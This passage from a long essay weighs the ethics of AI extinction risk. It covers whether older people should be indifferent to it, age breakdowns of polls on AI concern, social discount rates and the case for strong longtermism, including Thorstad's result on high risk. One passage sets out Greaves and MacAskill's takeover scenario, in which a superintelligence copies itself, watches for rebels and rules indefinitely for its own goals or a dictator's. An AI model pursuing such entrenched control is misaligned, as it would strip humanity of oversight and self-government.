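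A better reason to widen her concern is that her family can't continue without other families. A descendant ten generations on will have up to 1,023 other ancestors from her generation. If she wants great-great-grandchildren, she has to want other people's families to survive too.

It may not matter much whether people in the future descend from us in the usual way. Crocker (2021) doubts Scheffler's view that we want the familiar chain of generations to continue, and argues that we would and should care about our successors even if their connection to us were strange. For example, many people would presumably find some comfort in the prospect of robots raising a new generation from frozen embryos centuries after everyone else had died.

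### People without children

Scheffler deliberately avoids basing his argument on children, because an appeal to descendants excludes everyone who has none. He thinks people want the future to feel less like a gathering of strangers and more like "a party one had to leave early". Children can make it feel that way, but so can friends, nieces, students, a church or a country. A childless teacher may have a stronger tie to the next generation than a father who never sees his sons.

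Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that being attached to humanity, rather than contributing to its future, gives us reason to care so much about its survival. If he is right, a retired person who has no close ties or unfinished work and no longer contributes anything could still be worse off if humanity ended. But his argument doesn't apply to someone who doesn't feel the attachment.

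### Does love for young and old cancel out?

Bostrom accepts that old people might want superintelligence later than pure self-interest would suggest, for the sake of their grandchildren. But young people also love their parents and grandparents, and may want it sooner for their sake. He thinks these two concerns might be "roughly a wash".

His claim works well for one grandmother of 80 and one grandson of 20. If the risk from the launch is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers her chance of survival by about two percentage points and raises his by about the same amount. If each cares as much about the other as about themselves, the gain and the loss nearly cancel.

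Most families are less evenly balanced. If the grandmother has four 20-year-old grandchildren and counts all five lives equally, the best wait is about five years, although she would choose no wait for herself alone. A 20-year-old who weighs the lives of four living 80-year-old grandparents in the same way would want to launch at once instead of waiting 20 years. These effects may balance across a whole society, because the same family tie that makes a grandparent more willing to wait makes a grandchild less willing. The grandmother would still care about what happens to her grandchildren.

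Concern for young relatives and concern for old ones also conflict only when making AI safer requires delaying it. People who care about relatives of any age have reason to support safety work that causes no delay.

Bostrom notes that people may also have preferences about possible future generations, but leaves these out. A great-grandchild who hasn't been conceived can't die during the wait or lose anyone they love. So if waiting a year makes the child more likely to have a life one day, it does so at no risk to the child. If the grandmother with one grandson also counts one future great-grandchild equally, the best wait rises from almost nothing to about two years, and each further great-grandchild she counts makes it longer.

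On the strict person-affecting view, a child who never exists loses nothing. But a grandmother does exist, and if she badly wants her family to continue, its end could be a loss to her even after her death. Nagel's point that something can be bad for a person who never experiences it supports this, though many philosophers doubt that anything can harm the dead. But her loss can't be larger than her concern. Hardly anyone cares a trillion times as much about a trillion descendants as about one, so this argument can't produce losses as enormous as those the impersonal view counts.

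### When would indifference be a mistake?

An eighty-year-old may say that AI risk doesn't matter because she will be dead by then. Whether this is mistaken, selfish or reasonable depends on the view one takes:

| View | What she loses if the catastrophe comes after her death | Her indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Only experiences can be good or bad for her | Nothing | Selfish, because younger people would die |
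| Scheffler | Part of the value of whatever she hoped would last | Mistaken about her own life |
| Wolf | Less, because most of what she did was worth doing anyway | Mostly selfish |
| Frankfurt | Something, if she wants humanity to continue | Selfish, but not mistaken if she has no such desire |
| Concern for kin | The future of the people she loves | Mistaken if she loves anyone younger |
| Greaves's ordinary moral view | Her own loss is beside the point | Morally wrong, because future people matter |

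Her indifference would be reasonable on some of these views if humanity ended without hurting anyone, for example because everyone freely decided not to have children. She could then say that nobody was worse off and that she had no wish for humanity to continue. She can't say that nobody is worse off in an AI catastrophe that kills her neighbours' children, even if she has no family and every project she cared about is finished.

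## Are older people in fact indifferent to AI risk?

Few older Americans call themselves indifferent to AI. Between March 31 and April 2, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to choose words for how they felt about advances in AI. Of those aged 65 and over, 9% chose "indifferent", compared with 11% of those under 30 and 16% of those aged 30 to 44. In the oldest group, 53% chose "concerned", a higher share than in any other age group.

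But these answers are about AI in general. An eighty-year-old could be concerned about scam calls without thinking about extinction, so questions about human extinction are a better test of the premise.

### Worry about AI in general

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report the results up to June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited:

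| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

People aged 65 and over have been the most concerned group every year, though the youngest group has nearly caught up, narrowing the gap from 20 points in 2024 to 4 now. People aged 50 to 64 are now the least concerned, after a 12-point fall since 2023, so concern doesn't simply rise or fall with age.

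Worry about jobs probably explains much of the rise among the young. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, according to McClain and Park. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) cites a poll in which 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. In a May 2026 YouGov poll, 60% of under-30s were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs that they and their families depend on.

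People aged 65 and over are the least likely to expect job losses from AI, though 63% do. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each. In the first, from February and March, 73% of the oldest group were not working, and only 8% worried about losing their own job or hours to AI.

Older people's concern about AI must mostly be about something other than their own wages. In YouGov's spring survey, 65% of people aged 65 and over thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 14% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Among under-30s the figures were 54% and 20%. This pattern fits people who worry about the world they will leave to others, but it also fits people who just dislike what they read about AI in the news.

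The second Annenberg survey, from June and July, offers some support for the idea that older people are more relaxed about AI. In it, 47% of under-30s expected AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. But in Pew's June survey, the oldest group was the most concerned. These results can both be right, because Pew asked how people feel and Annenberg asked what they expect. Among the older people in the Annenberg survey, 37% thought good and bad effects would be about equal and 12% were unsure. People who don't know how AI will turn out can easily be more concerned than excited about it.

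Older people were also more likely to expect AI to be good for medical research in the earlier Annenberg survey, at 63% compared with 43% of under-30s. On Bostrom's reasoning, that benefit gives them a selfish reason to want AI sooner. But in YouGov's May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, more than in any other age group.

| Opinion (2026) | Under 30 | 65 and over | Source |
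|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative effect on the United States | 47% | 30% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | 73% | 63% | McClain and Park |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 74% | 70% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI should be more regulated | 68% | 83% | YouGov, spring |
| AI is moving too fast | 64% | 79% | YouGov, May |

On the questions closest to policy, older people favor caution at least about as much as younger people do. A general dislike of new technology might explain some of this, but a politician who wanted to slow AI down would have older people's support either way.

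### Fear of extinction

The premise had much better support three years ago. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Among under-30s, 60% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Another YouGov poll that month, of 20,810 adults, also found that older people were less concerned.

Most of that gap had little to do with AI. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, the gap was just as wide, at 62% to 29%. It was about as wide for climate change, asteroids and even an alien invasion. But young and old were equally concerned about nuclear weapons and world war. If older people were indifferent to extinction because they had few years left, they should have been indifferent to nuclear war too. A likelier explanation is that they found some of the other threats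 less believable, or at least less imminent. Only 13% of them thought humanity was likely to end within ten years, compared with 30% of under-30s. (This is only part of the explanation, because YouGov found that the ages differed more in their concern than in their estimates of the odds.)

By the spring of 2026, the age gap in concern about human extinction from AI had almost disappeared. The share of people who were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race was 43% among under-30s, 43% at 30 to 44, 48% at 45 to 64 and 44% at 65 and over. Since 2023, concern had fallen by 17 points among under-30s and risen by 14 points among people 65 and over.

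The new survey included only 209 people aged 65 and over, so the margin of error on the difference between the youngest and oldest groups is about 11 points. The survey could have missed a true gap of ten points in either direction, but not one of thirty. The two surveys also led up to the question differently, and in 2023 YouGov did not ask it of people who had already said that AI could not possibly end humanity.

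In the oldest group, 17% were "not at all concerned", compared with 8% of the youngest, but so were 20% of people aged 30 to 44. Many young people were unsure.

None of these age figures is recent enough to include the effect of the warnings from Anthropic staff in September. Later polls give only overall results, and those vary enormously with the wording:

| Date | What people were asked about | Share who agreed |
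|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| March 2025 | The same | 37% |
| June 2025 | The same | 43% |
| October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| March–April 2026 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

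The two figures from the first half of 2025 come from YouGov (2025). The October figure comes from YouGov's (2025) survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, as described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The 27% is from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and the 73% is from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

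Some of the variation is easy to explain. Questions about concern should usually get more agreement than questions about what is likely, because a person can be concerned about something they think has a 5% chance of happening. Quinnipiac also asked about a much weaker claim, that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, at the end of a month of alarming news. The difference between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, because both questions were about what was likely. Perhaps some people think AI could destroy humanity, in the sense of ruining it, without killing everyone.

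People's answers are also inconsistent. In 2023, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it, even though anyone with the second concern should also have the first. The same inconsistency may have affected another YouGov survey, which asked about "a technology" ending the human race. It found that 41% were concerned, slightly fewer than are usually concerned about AI, which is itself a technology. Naming a specific cause seems to make the danger easier to picture.

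Smaller changes to a poll affect its results less. YouGov ran its second poll in April 2023 partly because critics thought the first had primed people to fear AI. The second poll dropped the leading questions and listed AI among eight other threats, but the result was still 46%.

Because answers depend so much on a question's wording, it makes sense to compare age groups only within a single question. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that the figure was similar at every age.

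Age is a poor predictor of who worries about AI. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies how people reason, tried to predict people's concern about AI from their demographic characteristics and could explain only 8% of the variation. Being a woman and being spiritual helped slightly to predict concern, and other characteristics added very little. Politics mattered little in that study, but political differences have since emerged in concern about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%.

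### Outside the United States

Nearly all the polls that break down views on AI extinction by age are American, and young people in other countries may feel differently. When King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the United Kingdom in April, 41% said they were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Among university students, 43% thought it was positive, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

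In the United States, by contrast, only 11% of under-30s told Annenberg that AI would be good for the country. The comparison is loose, because students are a minority of young people and the two surveys asked different questions. But it is a reason not to assume that young people everywhere are turning against AI.

Younger people in both countries worry about AI's effect on their work. One in three British adults, and nearly half of those under 50, think AI could put their job at risk, according to the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*.

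### Age, generation or events?

A single survey can't show whether getting older changes how people feel about AI, because any difference between old and young could be an age effect or a cohort effect. Aldy and Viscusi had the same problem with workers. A woman of 80 who is calm about AI may be calm because she has little time left, or because she has lived through other predictions of doom that didn't come true. If the reason is her age, today's young people will probably calm down too as they get older, but if it is her generation's experience, they may not.

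Repeating the survey helps, but events between surveys can also change people's minds. A person's age and year of birth together determine the date of the survey, so statisticians can't fully separate the effects of age, birth year and survey date without an extra assumption.

Even so, Pew's figures suggest that events caused the rise in concern. Concern among under-30s rose by 24 points in five years, although the group was no older at the end. Some members had turned 30 and younger people had replaced them, but about seven of the twelve birth years in the group were the same in 2026 as in 2021. For this turnover alone to explain the rise, the newcomers would have to be nearly 60 points more concerned than the people they replaced. It is much more likely that people who stayed in the group became more concerned. Fear of extinction among the over-65s rose from 30% to 44% in three years, which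 is far too fast for ageing to explain.

Climate change has been a political issue for longer than AI risk, so there is more evidence about it. In Gallup's *Global Warming Age Gap* (2018), 70% of Americans aged 18 to 34 worried about global warming a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 56% of those aged 55 and over. This appears to support the idea that people care less about the future when they have fewer years left to live.

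Milfont and colleagues (2021), in *Ten-year panel data confirm generation gap but climate beliefs increase at similar rates across ages*, followed tens of thousands of New Zealanders from 2009 to 2018. Older people started out less convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans, but their belief grew about as fast as everyone else's. Their lower starting point therefore looks more like a cohort effect than an effect of ageing.

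People may also exaggerate how little the old care. *Who cares about climate change?* (Policy Institute at King's College London and New Scientist, 2021) found hardly any difference between British generations in the share who thought environmental problems justified big changes to the way they live. Older people were less likely than the young to think changing their own behaviour was pointless.

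### Do people care less about posterity as they age?

The psychologist Erik Erikson, whose theory Hiller mentions, called concern for the next generation "generativity" and thought it became most important in middle age. *Generativity among young, midlife, and older adults* (McAdams, de St. Aubin and Logan, 1993) tested this by measuring people's concern for the next generation, their goals, what they did for others, and how they told their life stories. On the four measures combined, people around 40 scored higher than people in their twenties or around 70. But on goals and life stories, the oldest group also tended to score higher than the youngest.

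The study suggests that concern for posterity may decline somewhat after middle age without disappearing, and that older people may have more of it than the young. But the study was small, and it compared people of different ages at one time, so it can't separate the effects of age from those of generation.

In *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012), Wade-Benzoni and colleagues found that reminding people of death can make them more generous towards future people, rather than more selfish. One possible reason is that leaving something behind is a way to live on after death.

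Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) prompted this motive in *How Will I Be Remembered?* by asking some Americans to write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. These people then gave more to an environmental charity than a comparison group did, and expressed stronger intentions to protect the environment. The experiment shows that thinking about a legacy for a few minutes can change behaviour, at least briefly, but not that old people think about their legacies more often than young people do.

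Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI risk. The motive might work even better there, since a legacy needs somebody to inherit it. But it might also work less well, because anyone can plant trees, while few people know what they could personally do about superintelligence.

Economists usually measure patience by offering people a smaller sum now or a larger one later. In *Temporal Discounting Across Adulthood*, Seaman and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of dozens of studies and found no reliable link between age and patience. The delays in such studies are mostly short enough for an older person to expect to collect the money, so the results are weak evidence of how much anyone cares about the year 2100, but they do count against the idea that older people live only for today.

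Age may also matter less than whether someone has young people to worry about. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN article from September, describes how Molly Kinder stopped in her tracks when she read AI insiders' warnings while walking home from her children's elementary school. Her reaction shows how a forecast about humanity can become a worry about particular people, though one case can't show how common that worry is. Grandparents can have the same worry. A survey that sorts people only by age would miss this difference, because it would group a grandmother of six with a man her age who has no family.

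### Why belief does not become a priority

If older people aren't especially indifferent to AI risk, something else must explain why it plays so little part in elections. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

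That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a priority. They were roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of those who didn't. Both ratios are approximate because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had little effect on how voters ranked it.

Older people can't be the main reason so few voters chose AI. They make up about a quarter of registered voters, so even if none of them had chosen it, the share among younger voters would have been only 8%.

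Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The poll offers a little support for this explanation. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which have had the most contact with AI.

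Another reason someone might expect extinction and still vote on the price of food is that they think extinction is far off. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 51% of Americans thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, but only 18% thought so about the next ten. Someone who expects extinction centuries from now can reasonably put this year's rent first.

People face no consequences for telling a pollster that something is "likely", so the answer may not reflect a strong belief. Coleman and colleagues got a median estimate of 5% from Americans, which is far below what "likely" usually means.

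AI is also only one of the threats people fear. When YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three threats most likely to cause human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war and 34% climate change. Nuclear war seldom decides elections either. Everyday problems feel more pressing to people than any of these threats. In June 2026, British adults most often named the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%) as important issues facing the country, according to ONS (2026), Britain's statistics office.

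Many people also find AI useful. In the October 2025 poll that SmarterArticles describes, 85% of those who had used chatbots said the chatbots were at least somewhat helpful. It is hard to treat something as an emergency while using it for everyday tasks, although people feared nuclear war while using nuclear electricity.

Americans give AI risk low priority but support measures to reduce it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want AI development to slow but not to stop. A politician who acted on AI risk would therefore annoy few voters of any age, but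 probably wouldn't gain much support.

Opinion could change quickly. The Argument's survey took place before the September warnings, and the magazine's Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that voters won't make AI a higher priority without a crisis. An accident that killed a few hundred people might be enough. But if no such accident happened before a superintelligence acted, voters of every age would recognize the danger too late to vote on it.

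## How much should the far future count against the present?

Voters who put this year's bills ahead of human extinction give the present more weight than the future. Governments do the same when they use a discount rate. At 3% a year, a benefit 200 years away counts for about 0.3% (1/1.03²⁰⁰) as much as the same benefit today, so a government using this rate would spend less than $3 now to produce $1,000 of benefits in 2226.

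### What goes into a discount rate

Economists usually work out the rate with a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. The growth rate g is how fast average consumption rises each year, and η measures how fast extra income loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

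Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, lists the values that several economists have used. The last two columns here follow from them:

| Economist | δ | g | η | Discount rate | Weight of $1 in 200 years | Weight of equal welfare in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1 | 1.4% | 6% | 82% |
| Nordhaus (2008) | 1% | 2% | 2 | 5% | 0.006% | 14% |
| Weitzman (2007) | 2% | 2% | 2 | 6% | 0.0009% | 2% |

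The final column matters most for extinction. Growth is a good reason to discount money, because people in 2226 will probably be richer and need an extra dollar less. But being richer won't make survival less valuable to them, so δ is the only part of the discount rate that applies to lives and happiness.

### Is a later life worth less?

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued that δ should be zero. They asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had wanted more dessert one evening. If δ were 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would count as much as about 700 million deaths today.

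Cowen and Parfit examined each of the usual reasons for discounting future benefits. Later benefits may never arrive, later people may be richer, and invested money grows. Each can be a good reason in a particular case, but none is about time itself. If engineers aren't sure that a dam will last, they should estimate the chance that it fails, rather than take the same percentage off every future benefit, including the ones they are sure of.

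Greaves retells another argument, from Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, she would be slightly happier in the next, and the difference would affect no one else. The later life seems better, but with a positive rate of pure time preference (δ), the earlier one can count as better.

The economist Kenneth Arrow replied that treating all generations equally would demand too much. On some plausible assumptions, people today would have to save more than two-thirds of their income for successors who will probably be richer than they are. That sounds excessive, but there are ways to avoid it without treating generations unequally. A higher η reduces the savings required, because it gives less weight to extra money for rich people. Cowen and Parfit could also say that future happiness matters just as much as present happiness without saying that everyone must always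 do whatever produces the most happiness.

Another argument for a positive δ is that people discount the future, and a democratic government should respect their preferences. But those preferences are a poor guide to setting δ. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. A government that used this rate would value a benefit ten years away at only 6% of the same benefit today, so it would rarely fund long-term projects such as railways.

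Pure time preference also affects people who are already alive. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that generations overlap, so a policy that discounts future welfare disadvantages today's young people. At a pure rate of 3% a year, the life of someone born 25 years after you counts for about half as much as yours, even if both lives are equally long and happy.

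### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute about discounting concerns climate change. In 2006, a review for the British government by the economist Nicholas Stern called for sharp and immediate cuts in emissions. Its discount rate of 1.4% was much lower than the rates in traditional climate models, according to *Debating Climate Economics* (2019). At that rate, preventing $1,000 of damage in 200 years is worth $62 today, compared with six cents at the 5% rate used by the economist William Nordhaus.

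In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) argued that Stern's conclusion depended on the near-zero rate of time preference together with his choice of η. The Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern* includes his example of scientists discovering a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. On Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying about $7 trillion at once, or 15% of the world's yearly consumption, to remove the wrinkle, a result Nordhaus called "completely absurd".

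The sum is so large mainly because the damage never stops. With a δ of 0.1%, losing the same share of income every year forever counts for about 1,000 times as much as losing it for a single year. If scientists could know that the damage would last for thousands of years, $7 trillion might not be absurd. Nobody could know that, which is a reason to doubt the forecast rather than to care less about future people.

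In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) distinguish two ways of setting a discount rate, one based on market prices and the other on ethics. Nordhaus took the market approach, wanting a rate that fits what people earn on their investments. This is reasonable, because if other investments earn 5%, a climate project that earns 3% may be a poor way to help future generations. People could invest the money elsewhere and leave their descendants more. But this argument doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to inherit the money.

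Neither side disputes discounting future benefits for the chance that people may not be there to enjoy them. Stern set his 0.1% annual rate to allow for this. It implies about a 10% chance that humanity dies out within a century.

AI could raise that allowance a great deal, depending on whether the risk is temporary or recurring. A single 10% risk in the next decade, with none after that, would leave every later year with 90% of its weight, however distant. A 10% risk in every decade would leave a year two centuries away with only 12% of its weight, and a year ten centuries away with 0.003%.

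### The case for strong longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes it the first priority in the most important decisions today. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, apply this to decisions such as how to spend money that could go to any cause, or which career to choose. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, note that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and choices.

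Greaves and MacAskill begin with one of the best ways to save lives now, giving people bednets to protect them from malaria. This saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then ask whether $100 could do more for people living over a century from now.

The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict, so money meant to help the far future has to change something that lasts. Extinction is permanent, and Greaves and MacAskill think that rule by a superintelligence could last too, because a superintelligence could copy itself, watch for rebels and never grow old. It might pursue its own goals or those of a dictator who built it. The population could be vast with or without such rule, so this part of their case doesn't depend on whether creating more happy people makes the world better.

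For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century, which they consider very cautious, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent one in a hundred of those catastrophes. That reduces the risk by one in 100,000, so $100 reduces it by one in a trillion. If 100 trillion people are still to come, this is equivalent to saving 100 lives. They make similar estimates for pandemics and for asteroids:

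| $100 spent on | Lives saved if 10¹⁴ are still to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The first column assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. The last column is Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, though they think the true average is higher. A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with 10³⁶ lives would add 10³² lives to the average.

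AI safety saves more lives than bednets in every column, but it would not if the future population were small. Present American birth rates would lead to 15 billion future people, and $100 spent on AI safety would then save only 0.015 of their lives. If the risk were 10% instead of 0.1%, it would save 1.5 lives, well ahead of bednets. Both estimates rely on the guess that $1 billion prevents one catastrophe in a hundred, for which Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard evidence. They were also writing when few people worked on AI safety, and they expect each extra dollar to do less good as spending grows.

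The argument also works only if the discount rate δ is almost zero. At 1% a year, all future years together count for only about 100 times as much as this year, even if humanity lasts forever. With ten billion people living 80 years each, that equals about 12 billion lives, however many trillions of people are actually born.

### Betting on tiny chances

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸ people. On average the gamble saves a thousand times as many lives, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it favours such gambles however small the chance, as long as the prize is big enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible reasons their argument could fail.

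Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid. If you have a certain benefit, exchanging it for a slightly less likely but far larger one seems a good trade, and so does each similar trade after that. After enough trades, you have given up the certain benefit for a minuscule chance of a gigantic one, which is the fanatical choice. To avoid it, you have to refuse some trade in which the chance falls by almost nothing, no matter how much larger the benefit becomes.

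Their other answer is that the chances aren't so tiny. People wear seat belts even though driving 500 miles carries only about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk from AI by more than that, one in 100,000. But a donor who gives $10,000 reduces the risk by only one in ten billion, so the objection is more serious for individuals than for governments. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, also argue that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions.

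The second answer works better for AI than for asteroids, because someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is not worrying about a remote possibility. Even in the column that leaves out the remote possibility of humanity filling the galaxy, AI safety beats bednets by a factor of 4,000.

### Not knowing what will help

Greaves and MacAskill themselves give the example of a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have decided that the best thing for posterity was to spread Christianity, by force if necessary. Hardly anyone then would have thought that bringing forward the scientific revolution might do far more good, and people today may be missing something just as important.

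Greaves and MacAskill reply that we only need to find an action that does more good on average than bednets, not the best possible one. They think it is too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. Extinction is also one of the easiest long-run effects to foresee, because it can't be reversed.

But it can be hard to tell which actions make extinction less likely. The philosopher David Thorstad gives an example in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Technology for deflecting asteroids could protect humanity, but it could also steer them towards the Earth, and Toby Ord thinks that developing it would be a mistake. AI safety has a similar problem. A technique that makes AI easier to control also makes it more useful, so companies may build more powerful systems sooner.

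When people don't know what would help, they can pay for research or save their money for later. Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 for each of two American cities in 1790, and by 1990 Boston's share had grown to almost $5 million. Saving might be a sensible way to prepare for distant dangers, but not for a danger that could arrive within ten years.

### Duties to people alive now

Most people think parents may put their own children first. Perhaps people alive today may likewise put one another ahead of the people of the year 3000. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, thinks special ties like these offer the best ethical defence of pure time preference. He discusses Parfit's objection that such ties give us no reason to discount grave harms. For example, being allowed to spend more on your own child than on a stranger's doesn't entitle you to gravely harm the stranger.

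Special ties also don't fade in the way a discount rate requires. People today are roughly as unconnected to the year 4000 as to the year 3000, so the weight of future people should level off at some point instead of shrinking towards zero. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, a preference for the living favours bednets over AI safety only if a living stranger counts more than 4,000 times as much as a future one.

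Greaves and MacAskill argue that helping others outweighs special ties when the stakes are very high, helping requires fairly little sacrifice, and nobody has to violate anyone's rights. In a war, for example, people accept that they may have to give up luxuries and live apart from their families.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, defends a different objection, based on the view that we shouldn't add up small benefits to many people and weigh the total against a large benefit to one person. If $100 for AI safety improves each future person's prospects by one in a trillion, none of them has nearly as strong a claim to the money as a child who needs a bednet.

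Greaves and MacAskill reply that people sometimes have a duty to vote, or to fight in a just war, even though one person's action makes almost no difference to anyone else. They concede that these examples don't involve leaving identifiable people to die. The objection seems to have some force against an individual donor who chooses AI safety over bednets, but it has less force against a government that could reduce everyone's risk by a percentage point.

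### Why a high risk can make prevention worth less

Contrary to what most people assume, a higher risk of extinction does not always make preventing it more valuable. Thorstad's paper shows that this is true even for someone who accepts everything longtermists believe about ethics.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

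v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries in expectation if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%, although in principle it could go on forever.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The benefit is therefore

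f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r has cancelled out. For example, this is the value of halving this century's risk from three different starting points:

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving this century | Value of surviving it | Benefit of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Rises from 80% to 90% | 5v | 0.5v |
| 2% | Rises from 98% to 99% | 50v | 0.5v |
| 0.2% | Rises from 99.8% to 99.9% | 500v | 0.5v |

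When the risk is higher, there is more of it to prevent, but a later catastrophe will also probably end the future sooner. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only as much as one century.

More optimistic assumptions don't raise the value of reducing risk by much while the risk stays high. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in this century alone is worth 0.5v, where v is the value of the first century. If every century is worth v, but people could cut the risk by a tenth in all of them, that would be worth 0.56v.

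Even one century contains a lot of human life. Suppose AI accounts for all of the risk and ten billion people live in each century. If $1 billion reduces this century's risk by one part in a hundred, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, that reduction is worth 100 million lives. This works out to 10 lives per $100, or 400 times as many as bednets save. Thorstad's result defeats the claim that preventing extinction is trillions of times more important than anything else, but there is still plenty of reason to prevent extinction.

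### Could superintelligence end the danger?

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad works out what it is worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century for a while and then falls:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |

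The dangerous period has to be short, and the time after it has to be almost completely safe. Thorstad compares this to the situation of someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

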